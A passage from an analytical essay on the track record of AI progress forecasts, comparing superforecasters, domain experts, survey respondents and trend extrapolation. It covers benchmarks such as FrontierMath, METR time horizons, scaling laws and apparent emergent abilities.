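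Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects from carbon capture to nuclear weapons. The AI outcomes among them came as a surprise to both groups, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
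|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average probability** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |
| **Average surprisal** | **3.7 bits** | **2.2 bits** |

The four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Someone who thought rapid improvement unlikely was bound to miss them together. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

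Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

The superforecasters must therefore have been more accurate on other subjects, and they were on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts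 more accurate only for AI. Their greater accuracy on AI may come partly from the optimism people tend to have about their own field.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. But that comparison covers questions on every subject, so it doesn't show that the rules beat people at forecasting AI. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. For the Olympiad, the no-change rule would have predicted that AI wouldn't win a gold medal.

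Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answers. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend.

The organisers hoped to learn whose views on human extinction deserved more trust, so they compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI benchmark results are therefore a weak reason to dismiss their lower estimates of catastrophe. A sharper test will come in 2030, the deadline for a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

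### What the wording does

The longest series of forecasts by AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading conferences, and more than 1,000 took part in the latest round. The respondents know the research well, but many have no practice at forecasting. The median answer to one question in 2023 was 70 years, but the average was 784,000 because a few respondents had entered enormous numbers.

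The best-known result is the forecast date for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2056 in the 2016 survey. The published midpoint was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 13 years earlier, 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys.

The wording of a question can move the date much further than that. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the midpoint for occupations was 2110, about 63 years later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found signs that people had reported the earlier date far more widely. He combined the two questions, changed the method of averaging, and got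 2073. The experts still disagreed widely, since a quarter of them would have put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

Forecasts also depend on whether a question asks for a year or a probability. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years away. When it asked other researchers for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30%. The gap was larger for occupations, where the year question put a 50% chance 70 years away and the probability question gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

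Researchers' forecasts depend so much on phrasing that we can score only their answers to particular questions, not a single settled opinion of the group. The 2016 survey included 32 questions about narrower tasks, such as writing a hit song. Researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

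Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the survey's 32 milestones six and a half years later. Allowing for the year a laboratory would need, he estimated that researchers had expected about nine of them within five and a half years, and he judged that ten had happened. There was therefore little sign of an overall bias, although text generation and programming had progressed faster than researchers expected, and robotics and game-playing more slowly.

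He gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. Another version of his analysis gives 0.21, and the arithmetic shows how little it takes to produce the difference. He rounded nearly every forecast down, so that each became 10%, 50% or 90%. A 10% forecast adds 0.01 to the total if the milestone hasn't happened and 0.81 if it has. Changing his mind about one such milestone would therefore move the average by

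(0.81 − 0.01) ÷ 32 = 0.025

which is enough to turn 0.19 into 0.21. Levermore was 90% confident only that between 7 and 15 milestones had happened. If the true number was 15, and the five extra ones had all been 10% forecasts, the score would be 0.31. The second decimal place therefore means very little.

The score of 0.19 is also less impressive than it looks next to the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Someone who expected nine milestones to be reached but didn't know which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. But the rounding made the researchers look less accurate than they were, since a forecast of 40% counted as 10%.

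Levermore also tested for bias by moving every forecast earlier or later.

| Change to the researchers' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| None | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times closer | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.26 |

(The summary of his post swaps the top and bottom figures, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The original dates did best, which suggests that the researchers' forecasts were neither much too late nor much too early. Rounding probably explains why moving the dates 1.2 times closer did so little harm, so this isn't good evidence that the forecasts were slightly late. Many of the answers were exactly five years. Multiplying five by 1.2 gives six, which is outside the five-and-a-half-year window, so a 50% forecast counts as 10%.

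These results stop in February 2023, before GPT-4, and the survey's ten-year forecasts did not come due until 2026. Forecasts from later rounds may be less accurate, since the median researcher's 2024 forecast for the Millennium problems was off by nearly three decades.

### Benchmarks and everything else

A group of enthusiasts did better when forecasting one year ahead. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* presents a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They forecast values for the end of 2025 and could add an 80% range. Most were readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

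| Question | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts' baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
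| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at an annual rate | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66% after publishing, so the share of ranges on that row may refer to the lower figure.)

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of forecasters' ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what good calibration requires. One median forecast was clearly too low, one somewhat low, one somewhat high and two nearly perfect, so there was no consistent bias. In Steinhardt's first contest, by contrast, professional forecasters had almost ruled out what happened on MATH. But the 81% figure is based on only five outcomes, because the more than one hundred forecasters were predicting the same scores.

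One of the near-perfect results, the FrontierMath forecast, was also partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and roughly 10% above it among those who answered after.

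The respondents' worst error was on revenue. Their outdated starting figure explains only part of it, because many also assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year. Even tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Only 58% of the respondents' ranges included the actual result, close to what the table of forecasters above gives for someone whose median is one standard deviation too low.

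They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. They put the chance at 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. That is a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, and most of it comes from the weapons question. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score it.)

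Metaculus users had shown a similar split between benchmarks and other measures a few years earlier. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, with prizes, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no bias overall, but users' underestimates of benchmark scores had offset their overestimates of the growth of computing power and of research papers. Some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI, such as a set on the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations.

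Despite the prizes, the crowd's forecasts were not very accurate. They only narrowly beat a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely, and they were less accurate than forecasts on Metaculus' other numerical questions. When the crowd's forecast was too high, it was usually far too high. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would fall below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the two. The crowd's ranges were therefore too narrow, at least on those questions.

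Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show whose long-term forecasts to believe, because people who agree on next year's scores can disagree by decades about what those scores imply for the arrival of human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks and typically expected human-level AI by 2030, which "would naively indicate" that such AI is on schedule. But respondents who expected it later than 2030 scored just as well, or very slightly better. Short-term accuracy also failed to settle the disagreement about extinction risk in the 2022 tournament.

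### Scoring before the deadline

The most ambitious current project is LEAP, the panel that mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and explained their reasoning in writing. For many questions, they give 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median.

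LEAP's forecasts for two benchmarks soon proved too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Models had passed both figures by September 2026. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Very soon afterwards, a model scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader of that post pointed out that 33% meant solving five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the jump in the score, though the forecast was still far too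 low.

On 20 April 2026, LEAP opened a survey that asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes.

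A list like this is weaker evidence against forecasters than it looks, because a forecast for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026 but can't turn out too high until 2030. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of arriving within five years. After two years, about five will have arrived. Anyone who scores only those five will find that events given a 50% chance happened every time, and will wrongly conclude that the forecaster underestimated the pace of progress.

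Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this bias with a simulation of 100,000 events and an imaginary forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 settled Metaculus questions, 35 of which had settled early and still had future deadlines when he collected the data. These made up 1.7% of the sample, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. The remedy is to leave out any forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its result is already obvious.

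For LEAP, that means setting aside the 2030 forecasts for now. The bias hardly affects the forecasts for the end of 2026, because they are almost due, and those on programming and time horizons were still too low.

### Which group came closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading "in six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months.

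His evidence includes revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo have found too fast overall, projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The consensus was more accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

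The comparison covers only a handful of questions, which Todd chose knowing that AI had just had an extraordinary year. His verdict on the company leaders is the least secure because they seldom gave probabilities, they didn't all answer the same questions, and someone has to decide which of their many remarks to count. The score also doesn't yet include their boldest claims. The LEAP paper describes them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by some date between 2026 and 2029, and most of its experts disagree.

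Whether a forecast is only "slightly" wrong also depends on whether the error is measured in years or as a ratio. If something promised in six months takes 18, the forecast is off by a year, but also by a factor of three. The median LEAP expert was off by a larger factor in the other direction on FrontierMath, expecting models to take about five years to pass a score that they passed in little more than one. This is only one question, and it resolved early.

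| Group | AI capabilities | Other questions | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 and 2025–26 | much too slow | too fast on climate technology, too slow on AI revenue | gave 10% on average to four AI outcomes |
| Domain experts, 2022 and 2025–26 | too slow | too fast on climate technology | gave 25% to the same outcomes |
| The public, 2025–26 | much too slow | – | not yet scored |
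| AI researchers, 2016 | about right up to early 2023 | – | too few questions to tell |
| Metaculus users, 2019–23 | too slow on benchmarks | too fast on computing power and papers | ranges too narrow where they expected too much |
| AI 2025 respondents | about right on benchmarks | too slow on revenue, too fast on public concern | ranges about right on benchmarks, too narrow on revenue |
| Company leaders, 2025–26 | slightly too fast | – | rarely gave probabilities |

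The rows aren't directly comparable. The AI 2025 respondents look most accurate, but they forecast only one year ahead, and many of them could take a major new model into account. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast two or three years ahead and had never seen ChatGPT. Only the 2022 tournament and LEAP put the same questions to different groups at the same time, and in both, superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts did.

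That difference may already be disappearing. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037. When LEAP repeated a 2025 question that used a ten-point scale to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, superforecasters' answers rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters are chosen partly for revising their forecasts when the evidence changes, so a ranking based on their 2022 or 2025 answers may be a poor guide to how accurate their next forecasts will be.

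There is much less evidence about overconfidence than about bias. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who ran his own forecasting exercise, concluded that his respondents were overconfident. The revenue ranges in the AI 2025 survey also suggest overconfidence, but the benchmark ranges do not. Most of the other studies recorded only a median or a single probability, which can show that people underestimated progress but not how well they judged their own uncertainty. LEAP's percentiles will allow a proper test as its questions come due. If an expert is well calibrated, about half of the outcomes should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles, with a quarter below and a quarter above.

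## Would extending past trends have prevented the surprises?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. This suggests that forecasters could avoid being surprised by AI by extending past trends, but they would still have to decide what to chart, on what scale and from which year. In Go, two people who extended the ratings of earlier programs got dates nine years apart.

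### From computing power to prediction error

The most regular trends in AI are scaling laws, which concern a language model's loss, its average surprisal at the next word. A developer trains several small models with different amounts of computing power C, records the loss L of each, and fits a curve such as

L = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The values of k and α come from the fit. If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

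A more detailed version, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use to compare models, has separate terms for a model's size N and its training data D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

If the amount of training data stays fixed, adding parameters to a model eventually barely improves it. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) underestimated this effect when it recommended using most additional computing power to train larger models.

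Training compute has grown roughly four- to sixfold each year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a forecaster can estimate roughly when models will reach a given loss. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss shows how well predicting loss can work. But experts have been surprised by models' abilities, not their loss. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that the smooth fall in loss encourages companies to build larger models, while nobody can say in advance which abilities those models will have.

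### From prediction error to test scores

To predict an ability, forecasters have to convert loss into a score on a task. They usually test models whose losses are known, fit a curve to the results, and read off the score at a lower loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss improved.

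Small changes in the experimental setup also mattered. On one test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean curve in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. The models' small size may explain some of this. One group used models with at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and the range of losses was sometimes too narrow to reveal a trend. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem.

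Loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work in which models trained on the same data had matching abilities when their loss was equal, even if they differed in size and design. But the training data did not stay the same for some of the most surprising results. Google's Minerva, for example, owed much of its MATH score to new training data and a new way of asking the questions, and a curve fitted to earlier models would not have accounted for either.

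Developers can predict scores more accurately if they can watch a model during training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its loss on individual words. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. Outsiders rarely have such information about a leading company's next model.

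### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that appeared abruptly in larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition of such an ability as one where a model performs no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, then does much better. If abilities arrive this way, extending the trend from smaller models would not predict them, because that trend is flat.

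Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the way researchers kept score. Suppose an answer has 20 characters and earns a mark only if all of them are right. If a model gets each character right with probability p, independently, it earns the mark with probability p²⁰:

| Chance of getting each character right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
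|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column seems to jump suddenly from near zero. Scott Alexander's scenes with several details worked the same way. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that some famous jumps disappear when researchers use a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer.

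Later work supports them in part. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems that require a chain of steps. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step and failed only on the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Division is not a new ability for a large model, so small errors had probably been adding up along the chain.

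Other jumps have remained even when researchers changed the metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once the loss drops below a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate" this tipping point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which two models had the same average prediction error but very different abilities.

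The choice of measure therefore explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. A smoother measure can help forecasters only if someone was recording it before the jump. People forecasting MATH scores in 2021 worked from the percentage of correct final answers, which had barely moved.

### S-shaped curves

Most forecasters skip loss altogether and extend the scores themselves. A score can't go below 0 or above 100%, so the usual choice is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

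y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where y is the score as a fraction, t is time, and a and b come from the fit. The same equation can be written as

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + bt

The left-hand side is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so an S-curve in the score is a straight line in the log-odds.

FrontierMath shows how much the scale matters. Models solved about 2% of its problems at the end of November 2024 and 40% at the end of December 2025, thirteen months later. The end of September 2026 was another nine months away. A straight line in the score gives

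40 + 9 × (40 − 2) ÷ 13 = 66%

A straight line in the log-odds assumes that the odds keep growing at the same rate. They rose from 2 ÷ 98 = 0.020 to 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 in thirteen months, a 33-fold increase, or about 31% a month. Nine more months at that rate would multiply the odds by 11.2, to 7.5, which is a score of 7.5 ÷ 8.5 = 88%. (Counting from early November to mid-September instead lowers the two estimates to about 64% and 85%.) Models reached 94%.

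Log-odds came closer, but any two points fit a line perfectly on any scale, so the fit itself is no evidence for one scale over another. The same two scores can produce almost any forecast:

| What the forecaster assumes | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The share of unsolved problems falls by the same proportion each month | 57% |
| The score rises by the same number of points each month | 66% |
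| The odds grow by the same proportion each month | 88% |
| The score itself grows by the same proportion each month | 318% |

The last row is absurd because constant percentage growth is possible only while scores are low.

The choice of starting point matters just as much. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model. A forecaster who extended a log-odds line from that score through the 40% reached a year later would have predicted only 53% for September 2026. Starting instead from the original score, published as "fewer than 2%", would have given a forecast of 92% if that score was 1%.

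Researchers were already fitting S-curves to benchmarks, so a forecaster had a good reason to use log-odds before anyone knew the result, but no comparable reason to use the 2% and ignore the 25%. A fair test needs many benchmarks, and the forecaster must set the rule for choosing data points in advance.

### Testing the curves on hidden data

Pimpale and colleagues ran such a test, called a backtest. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date, fitted curves to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the best later ones. Some of their methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used an S-curve to convert it to a score. This measure was either a weighted combination of other benchmark results or the model's Elo rating from a website where people pick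 the better of two chatbots' answers.

| Intermediate step | Typical error, starting from compute | Typical error, starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 13 points |
| Elo rating | 20 points | 10 points |
| Combined benchmark score | 11 points | 8 points |

The best forecasting method missed by about 8 percentage points, and forecasts based on release date were generally more accurate than those based on computing power. That may be because release date also reflects improvements in AI methods, while computing power does not. Eight points is a small error for a benchmark that goes from 2% to 94% in two years, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts.

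The same paper, published in February 2025, used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three harder benchmarks for January 2026. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted scores on the same benchmarks for the end of 2025, so their forecasts can be compared with the formula's.

| Benchmark | Curve | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 81% |
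| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (experts' baseline is 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve did slightly better than the crowd on the first two rows and much worse on the last. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench data came from agents that nobody had tuned for the test, and that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A person could adjust for that, but the formula did not. The crowd's judgment did not help on Cybench, where neither forecast did well.

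### How long a task can AI complete?

A single benchmark soon saturates, and its curve then can't show further progress. METR's time horizon takes longer to saturate because it measures all tasks in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a skilled person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a script. One of the hardest, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a financial program thirtyfold.

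They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on every one, and fitted

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the model succeeds on 36% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and a model usually finishes them much faster.

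GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the points in between lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days. As a check, Kwa and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, fitted a line to only the 2023–25 models, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019.

They then extended the line to tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings:

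6.5 × 207 days = 3.7 years, or about the end of 2028

The paper's own central estimate was mid-2029, because o3 was already above the trend line. The time horizon of 2024 models had been doubling every 143 days, and at that rate, the same calculation gives late 2027.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar calculation that Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, made in January 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra changed the year-end guess to more than 100.

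The new measurement was weaker evidence than it looked because its uncertainty range, 5.3 to 66 hours, included the roughly 6.5 hours that the old trend implied for that date. Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks gave Cotra better evidence. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, so the test had few tasks left that it couldn't do.

METR soon reached that limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evidence from METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is still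 exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Even within the reliable range, equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors started in the easier range. If that is right, the chart overstates progress in roughly 2023 and 2024 and, by comparison, understates later progress. Nguyen and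 Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

### The change of pace in 2024

All these lines assume a constant rate, but the rate seems to have changed around 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizon, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

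*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a later backtest, compared eight curves, ranging from a constant rate of improvement to growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. It tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it, mainly from the next six months. On three of four measures (the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models had started higher and were improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The speed-up may therefore be limited to programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check.

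Forecasters in early 2025 had no established faster trend to extend, because OpenAI had released the first reasoning models only in September 2024. Kwa and colleagues saw that o3 was well above their trend but had little confidence in the faster rate, which they had estimated from only seven models. Todd, unsure whether the new rate would last, often forecast a rate between the old and new ones.

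Epoch AI's figures show what was at stake. The best model scored 127 in April 2024 and 142 that December, a rate of about 22 points a year. Here is what each assumption implied for November 2025:

| Assumed rate from December 2024 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Old rate, 8 points a year | 150 |
| Halfway, 15 points a year | 156 |
| Rate of the previous eight months, 22 points a year | 162 |
| **Actual best score** | **154** |

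Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the actual score is roughly 152 to 158, which includes only the middle forecast. This is one case with two starting points, and nobody could have made the calculation at the time because the index did not yet exist. The result still suggests that Todd's compromise was reasonable, and that his FrontierMath forecast failed mainly because he was thinking in percentage points. New methods often bring a one-off jump as well as faster growth, and a forecaster who treats the jump as part of the trend will overestimate later progress.

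The size of the acceleration also depends on how Epoch AI built the index. The online essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not add the same amount of intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method also simplifies by looking for a single date when progress sped up, though a real acceleration might be gradual.

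Forecasters now face the same choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the 1.9-fold acceleration but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

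### How good is the underlying record?

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) examines whether the public data can support such forecasts. Of the 62 AI systems in its record, seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, mostly keep their training compute secret, and the sample has no compute figure for any closed model released in 2026. The 35 downloadable models all have compute estimates, but METR had not measured a time horizon for any of them. The public therefore can't test the full relationship between training compute and task length on the models that matter most.

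New versions of a test can also create false trends. METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one in early 2026, and seven models have results on both. Costa found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. The same progress that doubles the horizon every 207 days on the old tasks would then seem to double it every 172 days on the new ones. Seven models are too few to estimate the difference precisely, and it could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice this estimate.

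A similar comparison offers some support for log-odds. Six models had been tested on both MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor. Gains on the two exams were almost the same size in log-odds, but in percentage points they were about 30% larger on the new exam.

The record also relies heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in a shared task or method could affect them all. Costa chose the 62 systems by hand, and the proportions might differ in a fuller list. But Cotra, Epoch AI and the expert panel LEAP have also relied on METR's time horizon.

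### The five fields compared

The table sets the trends beside the experts' dates. The FrontierMath date extends the log-odds line from above until it reaches 94%.

| Result | Trend available | Date it implied | Date experts gave | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: beating a professional, then a champion | yearly gains of earlier programs | 2015 (Yamashita) or 2024 (Bostrom) | 2020 or earlier (Bowling) to 2024 (Coulom) | October 2015, March 2016 |
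| Proteins: 87 on the hardest class | contest scores | 2021 to 2025 | 85 by 2022, near-experimental accuracy in the late 2020s (AlQuraishi) | 2020 |
| Images: pictures from captions | none before 2021 | – | many decades for creative tasks (Osborne) | 2021–22 |
| Images: three of Alexander's five scenes | two strictly graded tests | May 2025 | 2023 (Metaculus users) | December 2024 by Alexander's count |
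| Language: 50% on MATH | scores rising very slowly with model size | no useful date | 2025 (Hypermind) | June 2022 |
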